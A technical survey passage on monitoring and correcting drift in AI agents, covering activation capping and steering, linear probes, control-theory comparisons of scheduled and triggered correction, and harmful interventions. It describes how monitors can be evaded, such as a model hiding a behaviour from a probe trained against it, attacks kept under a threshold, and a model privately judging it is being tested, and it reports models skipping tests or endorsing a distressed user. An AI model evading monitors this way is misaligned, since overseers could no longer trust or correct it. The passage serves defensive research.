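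There is less evidence on drift over a conversation. Lu and colleagues replayed a few conversations that had gone wrong, using the same user messages but with capping switched on. In one, Qwen had told a user, whose relatives were worried, that the user was "touching the edges of something real"; the capped model hedged and suggested healthier behaviour. In another, Llama had endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind; the capped model recognised signs of serious distress. However, these cases were hand-picked, and the users couldn't react to the new replies. The projection can't show whether capping worked, because the formula keeps it from falling below a set level whatever the model writes. An operator who wants to monitor the projection as well as cap it therefore has to read it before the cap applies.

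### Constant and conditional steering

The older way to use such a direction is to add a fixed amount of it to every activation, $h+\alpha v$. This is the internal counterpart of a scheduled reminder, since it acts whatever the model is doing. The difference from capping is easy to see with $\alpha=2$ and $\tau=5$:

| Projection before | After constant steering | After capping |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
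| 4.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 7 | 9 | 7 |

Constant steering pushes a model outside its usual range even when the model is already behaving well. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) notes that steering can make models refuse harmless requests and become less useful, and lists conditional steering among the remedies.

Researchers have made steering conditional in several ways. CAST, as *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes it, compares the current activation with a stored direction and adds the steering vector only if the two are similar enough. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes constant steering as treating every input as if it needed correcting, and instead varies the strength with the input. *GAPS* (2026) sets the steering separately for each generation step and each number in the activation.

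There is little direct evidence that steering only when a condition is met, rather than constantly, helps with drift. Lu and colleagues found that constant steering also cut harmful answers significantly, with slightly more refusals in some models. They did not compare it with capping at equal strength on the same tests, so their results don't show which is better.

A more direct comparison comes from *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which describes steering the speed and height of a robot's movements through the activations of the model that controls it. Constant steering changed the movements a lot but substantially reduced the share of tasks the robot completed. A controller that kept adjusting the steering strength in response to the robot's behaviour reached average success rates of 71% when steering height and 72.5% when steering speed.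 A controller that learned its adjustments by trial and error reached 73.9% and 76.1%, better than the robot did without steering. These results favour steering that responds to the robot's state over steering that ignores it. They are weaker evidence about triggers, because these controllers vary their strength continuously instead of waiting for a threshold, and robot arms differ greatly from coding agents.

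A correction that responds to the model's state may still leave some of the error in place. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) shows that common steering methods behave like a controller that reacts only to the current error, a type known to settle short of its target. The analysis treats the model's successive layers as time steps, so its result doesn't establish what happens over the steps of an agent's run.

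Conditional steering also needs a threshold suited to the model's current language and task. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that caps set on English text don't transfer to other languages. If a model's normal state in some language lies below the English cap, the formula raises it at almost every token, even when the model hasn't drifted. If the normal state lies far above the cap, the model can drift a long way before the formula corrects it. Long agent runs full of code and command output could cause the same problem, since Lu and colleagues calibrated their caps on short answers to questions.

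*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a gate that weakens the steering correction as a prompt becomes less similar to a set of reference prompts, and switches it off for the least similar ones. This avoids corrections based on irrelevant data, but it also means that an agent gets no correction in the least familiar situations, where an operator might most want one.

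### Probes on long inputs

Kramár and colleagues give the best public account of how probes perform in deployment. Their probes check prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests to help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate overall as a language-model classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and could pass uncertain cases to such a classifier. Google has since used the findings to put such probes into public versions of Gemini.

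The main difficulty was prompt length. A probe scores every token, and something has to combine these scores into one verdict. The researchers trained most of the probes and set every threshold on short prompts, then tested the probes on attacks hidden among whole code repositories. The ordinary long prompts they used to count false alarms averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines its token scores | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts |
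|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest single-token scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The plain average fails on long prompts because the other tokens dilute the attack's scores. Suppose 400 tokens of an attack score 4 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 1, which is above a threshold of 0. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is about −0.998, almost the same as a harmless prompt's average of −1.

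Taking the highest score avoids dilution but gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. The shop agent's conversation grows to about 300,000 tokens. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the run would have about a 26% chance of at least one. A threshold that works well in a short chat can therefore be far too low for a long run. Averaging over ten tokens before taking the highest value, as in the last row, removes many isolated spikes and keeps most of the signal. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

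Changes other than length also made detection worse. The ten-token probe, which the researchers chose for further work, missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns, even though its training data included such attacks. It missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The multi-turn attacks are the study's closest match to slow drift, because no single message reveals the attack.

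Kramár and colleagues monitored only what users sent, and they did not test whether a probe can flag an agent's run partway through. The highest score so far can never fall, so a probe that relies on it and fired at step 64 of the shop task would keep reporting drift after the agent had resumed testing. To trigger more than one correction, the harness would have to score only recent tokens or reset the probe after each intervention.

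### Internal monitors in late 2026

Developers have a growing reason to monitor models' internal activity. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, warns that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as more of its thinking goes unwritten. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A judge that reads an agent's explanations would also have less evidence if the agent wrote down less of its reasoning.

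Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally treated its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Unlike a linear probe, such a tool doesn't need labelled examples of a particular fault, so it might reveal drift that nobody thought to look for. However, the training rewards accurate rebuilding, not truthful description, and a person or an automated system still has to read the descriptions.

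Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) is similarly cautious about the wider field, describing many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits. As of December 2026, an internal monitor is therefore a reasonable addition to text checks and enforced rules, but a poor replacement for them.

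### Topic instead of behaviour

A probe learns whatever separates its two groups of examples, which may not be what the operator intended. Suppose the operator trains one to detect forbidden edits to `migrations/`, and the folder's name appears in every example of a forbidden edit and in none of the others. The probe can separate the two groups perfectly by detecting the name. If it does, it will also fire when the agent reads a file in the folder or writes in its plan that it must leave the folder alone.

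The remedy is to include good examples that look like bad ones, such as runs in which the agent discusses the folder but obeys the rule. Kramár and colleagues did this with harmless questions about cybersecurity, but it helped only partly. Their chosen probe raised false alarms on 6.7% of such questions and 0.7% of other short prompts. The Assistant Axis could also raise false alarms. Its readings differ so much between subjects that a threshold suited to coding could fire throughout a conversation about grief in which the model is behaving well.

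### Training against the probe

A developer whose probe detects skipped tests might be tempted to penalise the model for high scores during training. The total quantity that training tries to reduce would then be

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\sigma(w\cdot h+b),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Training works by following slopes, and the penalty's slope with respect to the activation is a positive number times $w$. Every update therefore pushes activations away from the direction that the probe reads. The model may come to skip fewer tests. But the penalty falls just as far if the model goes on skipping them and represents the decision along some other direction.

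In the three-number example, lowering the first number of the activation $(1.2,\,0.4,\,0.8)$ by 1 takes the score from 1.4 to −0.6, well below the threshold. If later layers adjust for the change, the agent behaves as before but the probe no longer fires. Developers can unintentionally apply a weaker form of the same pressure, for example by testing several versions of a model and releasing the one that sets off the fewest alarms.

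It is safer to keep the probe out of training and to check it regularly against behaviour the operator can measure another way. On the shop task, the harness can count untested edits, so a probe that stops firing while the count keeps rising is clearly no longer tracking that behaviour. There is no such count for an instruction like "keep the changes small", so a person would have to read a sample of runs to find out whether the probe stopped firing because the agent is obeying.

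## When does control theory favour acting on the state rather than the clock?

Control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system close to a target, allows exact comparisons of schedules and triggers in simple cases. In the best-known case, a state-based trigger leaves one third as much error as a schedule that acts equally often. This advantage disappears when drift is predictable, and under some conditions a schedule does better.

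### Feedback, clocks and events

Feedback control measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts on the difference. Periodic control does this at fixed times. For example, a computer might read a thermometer every minute and adjust the boiler each time. Event-triggered control acts only when the measurement crosses a limit, as a simple thermostat does when a room falls below 19 degrees. Engineers have long used event-triggered control for devices such as satellite thrusters, which are either on or off. Periodic control became the standard mainly because its mathematics is easier.

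A scheduled reminder is cruder than periodic control, because a periodic controller measures the state and adjusts its action to fit. This difference doesn't affect the comparison below, where every correction has the same result.

### The factor of three

Let $x$ be a system's signed distance from its target. Between corrections, $x$ changes at random, with a variance that grows by one per unit of time. Each correction instantly returns $x$ to zero. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) calculates the average of $x^2$ under scheduled and state-triggered correction.

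Under a schedule with a correction every $h$ units of time, the expected value of $x^2$ is $t$ at time $t$ after a correction. The average over the interval is

$$\frac1h\int_0^h t\,dt=\frac h2.$$

The 1999 paper prints $1/h$ here, but its final ratio requires $h/2$. Meister and Allgöwer (2023) also derive $h/2$ in *Performance implications of different p-norms in level-triggered sampling*.

For a trigger that fires when $x$ reaches $a$ or $-a$, the first thing to find is the average time between corrections. Let $m(x)$ be the expected time until the next one, starting from $x$. In a very short time $\Delta$, the quantity moves up or down by $\sqrt\Delta$ with equal probability, so

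$$m(x)=\Delta+\tfrac12\left[m(x+\sqrt\Delta)+m(x-\sqrt\Delta)\right].$$

As $\Delta$ shrinks, this becomes $\tfrac12 m''(x)=-1$. The expected time is zero at the thresholds, so the solution is $m(x)=a^2-x^2$. Every interval starts from $x=0$, so it lasts $m(0)=a^2$ on average.

The next thing to find is how much time $x$ spends at each value. It restarts at zero after every correction and never stays at a threshold, and its probability density falls in a straight line from a peak at zero to nothing at $\pm a$. The average error is

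$$\int_{-a}^{a}x^2\,\frac{a-|x|}{a^2}\,dx=\frac{a^2}{6}.$$

For a fair comparison, both policies must make the same number of corrections, so $h=a^2$. The schedule's error is then $h/2$ and the trigger's is $h/6$, so the schedule would have to correct three times as often to match the trigger's error.

The same ratio holds for a score that moves up or down by one point at each step. If a trigger resets the score to zero whenever it gets 5 points away, resets happen every 25 steps on average and the mean squared deviation is 4. Resetting it every 25 steps on a schedule gives a mean squared deviation of 12. Some scheduled resets come when the score is already near zero, and others come long after it has moved more than 5 points away.

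Part of the factor comes from squaring, which gives large deviations extra weight. If the harm is proportional to the deviation rather than its square, the averages are $0.53\sqrt h$ for the schedule and $0.33\sqrt h$ for the trigger, and the ratio falls to 1.6. The same paper's figure of 4.7 is less useful here because it compares a trigger that resets $x$ instantly with ordinary periodic control, which applies a constant push between measurements. That figure therefore mixes the effects of timing and of a stronger correction.

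Åström and Bernhardsson also examined systems in which a deviation tends to grow or shrink by itself. State-triggered correction had a larger advantage over scheduled correction when deviations grew and corrections were rare. Deviations might grow like this in an agent that imitates its own lapses. Drift that settles at an equilibrium, as in the model by Dongre and colleagues, is closer to the case where deviations shrink by themselves.

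### When drift is predictable

Now suppose that $x$ grows at a constant known speed $v$ instead of wandering. After each correction, it reaches the threshold $a$ in exactly $a/v$ units of time. A schedule with $h=a/v$ makes the same corrections at the same moments, and both policies have a mean squared error of $a^2/3$. Monitoring the state therefore uses resources without reducing the error.

The trigger's advantage therefore comes from unpredictability, and a case between the two extremes shows how much is needed. Suppose each run drifts at a constant speed, but the speed differs between runs and the operator doesn't know it in advance. If both policies make the same number of corrections overall, the ratio of the schedule's error to the trigger's is

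$$\frac{\text{mean of }v^2}{(\text{mean of }v)^2}.$$

If half the runs drift at speed 1 and half at speed 3, this ratio is $5/4$, so the schedule's error is 25% larger. If an operator could tell from the task which runs would drift faster, they could remove that difference by using a separate schedule for each group.

Sudden breaks are the opposite case. Suppose an agent follows a rule until a random moment, on average 100 steps after its last correction, and then keeps breaking it until it is corrected again. Resetting it every 100 steps leaves it in breach about 37% of the time. A trigger that detects each break at once makes the same number of corrections on average and leaves it in breach for almost no time. This comparison assumes that the monitor is perfect and that correcting the agent ends the breach. The second assumption fails for an edit to `migrations/`, which does its damage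 immediately.

### Tabuada's condition and triggers that fire too often

A fixed threshold suits a system that random disturbances keep pushing away from its target. For systems that should settle at the target, the control theorist Paulo Tabuada proposed a different condition in 2007, which Chu, Huang and Sun (2020), in *Event triggering control for dynamical systems with designable minimum inter-event time*, restate. Between events, the controller keeps acting on its last measurement, $x(t_i)$. That measurement becomes outdated, and the error is $e(t)=x(t_i)-x(t)$. A quantity $V$, which measures the distance from the target, changes at a rate of

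$$\dot V\le-\alpha(|x|)+\gamma(|e|),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are increasing functions that start at zero. The first term is the pull towards the target and the second is the harm from using an old measurement. The trigger fires when

$$\gamma(|e|)\ge\sigma\,\alpha(|x|),\qquad 0<\sigma<1.$$

Until then, the harm is less than a share $\sigma$ of the pull, so $V$ keeps falling.

For example, suppose $x$ starts at 12, the controller pushes it down at a speed equal to the last measured value, and the trigger fires when $|e|$ reaches half of $|x|$. After a third of a unit of time, $x$ has fallen to 8 and the error is 4, so the trigger fires. The controller now pushes at speed 8, and after another third of a unit, $x$ is 5.33 and the error is 2.67, so the trigger fires again. With no disturbance, the trigger keeps firing at equal intervals, as a schedule would, even though its threshold shrinks.

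Other triggers fire at ever shorter intervals. Gaps of 1, ½, ¼ and so on would fit infinitely many corrections into two units of time, which control theorists call Zeno behaviour. Tabuada's condition guarantees a minimum gap between events if the system starts in a bounded region around the target and there is a limit to how steeply the system's equations, the control law, $\gamma$ and the inverse of $\alpha$ can change ("Lipschitz continuous on compacts"). But Chu and colleagues point out that some popular triggers lose this guarantee under any disturbance, however small. A relative threshold is tiny close to the target, so trivial noise can cross it. A harness that became stricter as its agent improved could have the same problem, and a fixed lower limit on the threshold would help.

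An agent's harness can act at most once per step, so it can't exhibit true Zeno behaviour, meaning infinitely many events in a finite time. *Discrete-Time Event-Triggered Extremum Seeking* (2026) explains that the remaining danger in discrete-time systems is a trigger that fires at every step and so saves nothing. Even a proof that excludes Zeno behaviour may still allow very short gaps between events. The theorem in *Observer-Based Event-Triggered Control of Infinite-Dimensional Linear Systems* (2026), for example, gives no lower bound on the gaps.

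### What a cooldown costs

The simplest remedy is a cooldown, which imposes a minimum gap between corrections. The wandering system needs one because its gaps average $a^2$ but can be arbitrarily short. In *Event-Based Control over Networks*, Henningsson and Cervin (2006) calculated how a trigger that must wait at least a time $T$ between corrections compares with a schedule that corrects every $T$. For the wandering system, the best threshold gave about 20% less error than the schedule, with gaps 62% longer. A higher threshold gave the same error as the schedule, with gaps 180% longer.

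With a cooldown of 10 steps, the higher threshold leads to a correction every 28 steps on average. A schedule's error grows in proportion to its interval, so a schedule with the same interval would have 2.8 times as much error as the trigger. The cooldown therefore reduces the trigger's threefold advantage only slightly. With the lower threshold, corrections come every 16 steps and the advantage is only about twofold. If the system is much noisier than the designer expected, the trigger effectively becomes a schedule.

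### Checking by the clock, acting on the state

Continuous monitoring is often impractical, so engineers also combine clocks with triggers. In periodic event-triggered control, the system checks its state at fixed intervals but acts only if the trigger condition holds at a check. Delimpaltadakis, Laurenti and Mazo (2021), in *Abstracting the Sampling Behaviour of Stochastic Linear Periodic Event-Triggered Control Systems*, write the time of the next action as

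$$t_{i+1}=t_i+\min\{t\in\{h,2h,\dots,k_{\max}h\}:\ \phi>0\ \text{ or }\ t=k_{\max}h\},$$

where $\phi$ is positive when the state calls for action. Wink's observer has almost this form. The method guarantees a gap of at least $h$ without a separate cooldown. Åström and Bernhardsson found it nearly as good as continuous monitoring if the checks are much more frequent than the corrections.

Agent harnesses tend to leave out the maximum gap, $k_{\max}h$. It forces an action even if the trigger hasn't fired, so that the system can't run uncorrected forever. *Trade-Offs in Stochastic Event-Triggered Control* (Demirel, Leong and colleagues, 2017) includes a similar time-out to guard against faulty components. On the shop task, a harness could check every 5 steps and restate the two rules after 50 steps without an alarm. The restatement would give some protection against drift the monitor can't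 detect.

In self-triggered control, the controller uses the current state and a model of the system at each check to choose when to check next, instead of checking at regular intervals. If the threshold is 10 and the score can't change by more than half a point per step, it is safe to wait 16 steps after a reading of 2, but only 4 after a reading of 8. This could save many calls to an expensive judge. But it depends entirely on the assumed limit on how fast the score can change, and there is no useful limit for an agent that obeys a rule perfectly until it suddenly breaks it. Gemini CLI's check for loops, whose intervals the harness adjusts, is fairly close to this method.

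### Worst cases

Triggers have often outperformed schedules in simulations, but the 2017 survey *Event-Triggered Communication and Control of Networked Systems for Multi-Agent Consensus* noted that few results proved how large the advantage was. Some later theorems identify conditions under which the advantage disappears.

The factor of three is an average over random disturbances. Antunes and Hespanha (2023), in *Event-triggered control cannot improve the ℓ2 gain of h∞ optimal periodic control*, considered the most damaging disturbance instead. Their system changes according to

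$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the control and $w_t$ the disturbance. The output $z_t$ combines the deviation and the control effort, both of which should stay small. The ℓ2 gain is the smallest $\gamma$ for which

$$\sum_t|z_t|^2\le\gamma^2\sum_t|w_t|^2$$

holds for every disturbance of finite total size, starting from $x_0=0$. Let $\gamma_h$ be the best gain possible when the controller receives a measurement every $h$ steps. The theorem states that no combination of trigger and controller can both achieve a smaller gain than $\gamma_h$ and use fewer measurements than one per $h$ steps against every disturbance. It relies on these assumptions:

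- The system is linear. The control can steer every part of the state, the output reveals every part, and control effort has a cost.
- The trigger never waits longer than some fixed number of steps, though that number can be as large as the designer likes.
- The controller uses only the last measurement it received and the time since then. The trigger and the disturbance can depend on all the states since that measurement.
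- A longer interval makes the schedule strictly worse, so $\gamma_h<\gamma_{h+1}$.
- For some $\gamma$ between these two values there is a fixed margin, however small, with the following property. From any state and at any time of measurement, either the worst-case disturbance for that $\gamma$ makes the trigger fire within $h$ steps, or the trigger stays silent for longer than $h$ steps even if the disturbance's first push changes by up to that margin in one particular direction.

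The proof constructs a disturbance tailored to the trigger. Where the trigger could go a long time without firing, the disturbance is as large as it can be without setting it off. Otherwise, the disturbance makes the trigger fire at least as often as the schedule would. An attacker who knows a monitor's threshold could similarly keep each malicious instruction just below it, but the theorem covers only linear systems. The theorem also doesn't contradict the factor of three. Antunes and Hespanha note that triggers can strictly beat schedules on average squared error, and that a trigger can achieve lower error with fewer measurements against any particular disturbance.

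### Many quantities with one trigger

A schedule can also have a smaller average error when one trigger firing resets many quantities. *Time- versus event-triggered consensus of a single-integrator multi-agent system* (Meister, Aurzada and colleagues, 2023) studies $N$ "agents", which here are numbers that wander independently like $x$ and should stay equal to one another. They communicate over a connected two-way network without delays or losses. Each agent has a trigger that reads only its own state, and all the triggers have the same threshold. When any trigger fires, all the numbers reset to a common value. Error is the long-run average squared difference between neighbours. At equal average correction rates, the schedule has the smaller error once $N$ is large enough.

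In a large group, the number that crosses the threshold first is an outlier. You can infer almost nothing about the others from its position, so the resets might as well come at arbitrary times. The resets also come at uneven intervals, which are worse than even ones. When the length $T$ of an interval doesn't depend on the state, the average error for each number is $E[T^2]/(2E[T])$, which for a given average interval is smallest when all the intervals are equal.

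Meister and Allgöwer then showed that the problem came from the trigger rule rather than the goal of keeping the numbers equal. They studied a single system with $n$ components that wander independently and should each stay near zero. A trigger based on the overall distance from zero, $\sqrt{x_1^2+\dots+x_n^2}$, always beats the schedule, and its error is $n/(n+2)$ times the schedule's. A trigger that fires when any one component crosses a threshold loses to the schedule once $n$ is large enough, about 40 in their simulations.

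| Components | Trigger's error as a share of the schedule's (overall distance) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 40 | 95% |

A long specification could raise the same issue. Suppose a harness keeps a separate drift score for each of 40 rules and restates the whole specification whenever any score crosses a limit. If the scores drift independently and a restatement resets all of them, the harness would do about as well restating everything on a schedule. But if each rule has its own trigger and each message corrects only that rule, the factor of three applies again to each rule, provided that the comparison counts corrections rule by rule.

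Shared resources can also remove the advantage of acting on the state. *Shared Network Effects in Time- versus Event-Triggered Consensus* (Meister, Dürr and Allgöwer, 2022) found that on a heavily used network, triggers could do worse than schedules at the same average rate. A harness whose sub-agents all call the same judge when they run into trouble might have a similar bottleneck, though nobody has shown that the result carries over.

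### Noisy readings

All of these results assume a measurable state. There is no direct measure of how far an agent is from its specification, and for many rules the harness has only a judge's opinion, which is a noisy measurement.

*On Event-Based Sampling for LQG-Optimal Control* (Thelander Andrén, Bernhardsson and colleagues, 2017) proves that the factor of three still holds for some systems when measurements are noisy. For one wandering quantity, a schedule produces exactly three times as much error as the best trigger, and for $n$ of them, between $1+2/n$ and 3 times as much. These ratios apply only to the error that comes from correcting at intervals instead of continuously. Noise adds further error that no timing can remove. If it adds 10, and the rest is 12 for the schedule and 4 for the trigger, the totals are 22 and 14, a ratio of about 1.6.

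The result also requires a known linear model and random noise of known strength. With these, a standard method called a Kalman filter can combine all past readings into a best estimate, and the trigger acts on that estimate instead of the latest reading. Demirel and colleagues likewise assume that both the sensor and the controller have the model. No such model exists for a language agent. A judge's errors also aren't independent random noise. A judge that accepts the agent's excuse at step 140 will probably accept it again at step 145, so averaging the two judgments would not help.

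### Partial and failed corrections

In the derivation, every correction returns $x$ to zero, which is too optimistic for a reminder. Suppose instead that each one leaves a fixed share $\rho$ of the deviation in place. The same method as before then gives errors, at equal correction rates, of

$$\frac h2\cdot\frac{1+\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}\ \text{ for the schedule and }\ \frac h6\cdot\frac{1+\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}\ \text{ for the trigger.}$$

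If corrections remove only half of each deviation, both errors grow by two-thirds but their ratio stays exactly three, so in this model weak corrections are no reason to prefer a schedule.

The trigger's advantage shrinks if corrections sometimes fail completely and the trigger doesn't detect the failures. Suppose each correction has a probability $p$ of doing nothing, and the trigger measures only how far $x$ has moved since the last attempt, whether or not that attempt worked. The schedule's error becomes $h\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac{p}{1-p}\right)$ and the trigger's becomes $h\left(\tfrac16+\tfrac{p}{1-p}\right)$. When half of the corrections fail, the ratio of the schedule's error to the trigger's drops from 3 to about 1.3. A trigger that measures the actual deviation can do much better, because it can try again immediately. If each new attempt has the same even chance of success, the ratio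 rises to 4.5 for the same number of attempts. A harness should therefore check whether a correction worked before treating the problem as solved. But an agent that has just ignored a reminder may well ignore the next one, and a cooldown prevents an immediate retry.

A schedule can work better than a trigger if triggered corrections fail more often than scheduled ones. In the formulas above, a trigger whose corrections fail a quarter of the time only matches a schedule whose corrections never fail. This could matter for agents, because a triggered message arrives after a lapse, when the conversation already contains bad examples. In tests by Robinette and colleagues, models were less likely to obey a repeated rule after such examples. A scheduled reminder often arrives before any lapse, so it could be more reliable.

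### Theorems and analogies for language agents

Some recent work does apply event-triggered control to language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) contains a real theorem. A small, fast model processes a stream of data, and the system calls a language model when the fast model's internal state is too far from a reference. Let the threshold be $\delta$, rising by $\sigma$ with each step since the last call. If the distance can change by at most $L$ per step, with $L>\sigma$, and is no more than $\delta_0<\delta$ just after a call, then calls are at least

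$$\frac{\delta-\delta_0}{L-\sigma}$$

steps apart. With a constant threshold of 10, a distance of at most 4 after each call and a maximum change of half a point per step, the gap is at least 12 steps.

This theorem limits how often a system calls a language model, but it doesn't cover how well a correction keeps an agent on its specification. To use it for drift, an operator would have to know that each correction brings the score below $\delta_0$ and that the score can't jump. A reminder doesn't guarantee either condition. If it lowers the score only to 9, the guaranteed gap shrinks to 2 steps, and a sudden breach of a rule is a jump, which the theorem excludes.

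Other work has the structure of event-triggered control but not its proofs. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a steering agent that corrects goal drift. A fast process that uses little compute decides when to intervene, and a slower one works out what to do. Reinforcement learning trains the two together, and operators can control how often the steering agent intervenes. The reported improvements come from experiments and don't depend on a model of how drift develops. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found no consistent advantage for adaptive timing on simulated personas.

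The factor of three is an analogy for correcting a drifting agent, but operators can test the assumption behind it. They can run a monitor silently on uncorrected runs and record the step at which it would first have fired. These times will all be the same if drift has a constant known speed, while their standard deviation will be about 82% of their mean if it wanders as in the derivation. Tightly clustered times favour a schedule, because a clock can then time corrections almost as well as a monitor can.

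## When does a correction do more harm than good?

The control models account for corrections that fail, but not for corrections that make things worse, as they can with a language agent. An agent warned that it is probably failing may abandon a correct answer, and each correction uses up some of its remaining steps. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that corrections from an apparently accurate monitor could lower an agent's success rate by about 26 percentage points.

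### Recoveries and disruptions

Suppose an operator runs the same tasks twice, once without corrections and once with them. A task that fails the first time and succeeds the second is a recovery, and one that succeeds first and then fails is a disruption. Three rates describe the result:

- The baseline failure rate $p$ is the share of tasks that fail without corrections.
- The recovery rate $r$ is the share of those failures that succeed with corrections.
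- The disruption rate $d$ is the share of the baseline successes that fail with corrections.

Corrections therefore recover a share $p\,r$ of all tasks and disrupt a share $(1-p)\,d$, so the change in the success rate is

$$\Delta = p\,r-(1-p)\,d.$$

This is positive when $p\,r+p\,d>d$, or

$$p>\frac{d}{r+d}.$$

Corrections are less likely to help an agent that rarely fails. If an agent fails half its tasks, corrections help as long as $r$, the chance that a correction rescues a failing task, exceeds $d$, the chance that it derails a successful one. If the agent fails one task in ten, $r$ has to be more than nine times $d$.

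Vasudev and colleagues tested corrections on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that an agent carries out through text commands. In a pilot on 50 tasks with Qwen-3-8B, corrections rescued 12% of the runs that would have failed (the recovery rate) and derailed 56% of the runs that would have succeeded (the disruption rate). At those rates, corrections help only if the agent would otherwise fail more than $0.56/0.68$, or 82%, of its tasks. The agent failed 89%, so corrections should raise its success rate by $0.89\times0.12-0.11\times0.56$, or about 4.5 points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best type of correction raised it by 2.8 points.

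This is weaker support for the method than it looks. The formula is an identity, so rates from the pilot have to reproduce the pilot's own gain. The real test was the full set of 202 tasks, where only the direction of the gain on the 50 pilot tasks held up. The agent's baseline success rate was 5.8% on the full set, compared with 10.7% in the pilot. With the pilot's $r$ and $d$, that lower baseline implies a gain of about 8 points, rather than the 2.8 observed. The 2.8-point gain is also uncertain, because it was the best of four variants and its p-value was 0.014, while the paper's own correction for multiple tests would lower the threshold to 0.0125.

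### A critic that interrupts too often

The monitor was a critic, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that predicted after each action whether the task would fail. Its AUC was 0.94 on tasks it had not seen in training. When the predicted chance of failure passed 0.6, the harness intervened in one of two ways. It either undid the latest action and let the agent try again (rollback), or left the action in place and appended a warning that it might lead to failure and that the agent should reconsider. The warning didn't name a mistake. Each run allowed 15 actions and three interventions. The researchers tested both methods with the critic's raw probabilities and with recalibrated ones, for a total of four variants.

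Besides ALFWorld, the experiments used HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks. The table shows success without corrections, followed by the range across the four variants.

| Agent | HotPotQA (100 tasks) | GAIA (30 tasks) | ALFWorld (202 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 49.7–54.7% | 18.9% → 8.9–14.5% | 5.8% → 6.9–8.6% |
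| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 66.7–70.3% | 34.4% → 23.3–31.1% | 14.7% → 13.4–15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 34.7–38.5% | 46.7% → 12.2–16.7% | 16.1% → 15.3–16.6% |

The share of MiniMax-M2.1's HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. A Qwen-3-8B run shows how this can happen. The agent immediately identified the *Roseanne* actor who appears in *Scream 2*, but the critic intervened, so the agent started searching. The search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without giving its original answer.

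To find out how much the critic's judgement contributed, Vasudev and colleagues compared several ways of timing rollbacks for Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA.

| When the harness intervened | Success |
|---|---|
| Never | 57% |
| When the critic's prediction passed 0.7 | 54% |
| When the critic's prediction passed 0.6 | 51% |
| Only after step 5 | 53% |
| As often as the critic, but without its judgement | 49% |
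| At a random half of steps | 42% |

They conclude that most of the harm comes from interrupting the agent at all, rather than from bad timing. The middle rows are too close to rank, because the critic with a threshold of 0.6 scored 51% here but 54.7% with the same settings in the main experiment. Still, none of these policies did better than leaving the agent alone.

Even a perfect failure predictor would have added only 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA. It would keep every recovery and avoid every disruption, so its gain equals $p\,r$. Together with the measured losses, this gives the rates for rollback with recalibrated probabilities:

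| Agent on HotPotQA | Failure rate $p$ | Recovery rate $r$ | Disruption rate $d$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 43% | 18% | 18% | 49% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30% | 16% | 9% | 36% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 36% | 11% | 47% | 81% |

These rates are safer to use than the pooled counts in the paper's appendix. The appendix lists 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions for Qwen-3-8B across HotPotQA and GAIA, which would be a net gain, but the results show a loss on both benchmarks.

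This critic's alarms were inaccurate in use, so the experiment doesn't show that accurate alarms are useless. In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, 78 runs had at least three interventions. Qwen-3-8B could answer 58 of the questions unaided, so at least 36 runs had three or more interventions that they didn't need. The critic's AUC of 0.94 measures only how well it ranks runs, so many successful runs could still score above the alarm threshold.

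The condition also applies to each alarm separately. Let $q$ be the chance that a run would fail without help, given that the monitor has just fired, and let $r$ and $d$ now cover only corrections made at those moments. Correcting the agent then raises its expected success if $q>d/(r+d)$. A scheduled correction reaches every run that is still going, so its $q$ is close to the ordinary failure rate. When a monitor has few false alarms, $q$ can be much higher, so a triggered correction could help an agent that usually succeeds.

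### How much of this is chance?

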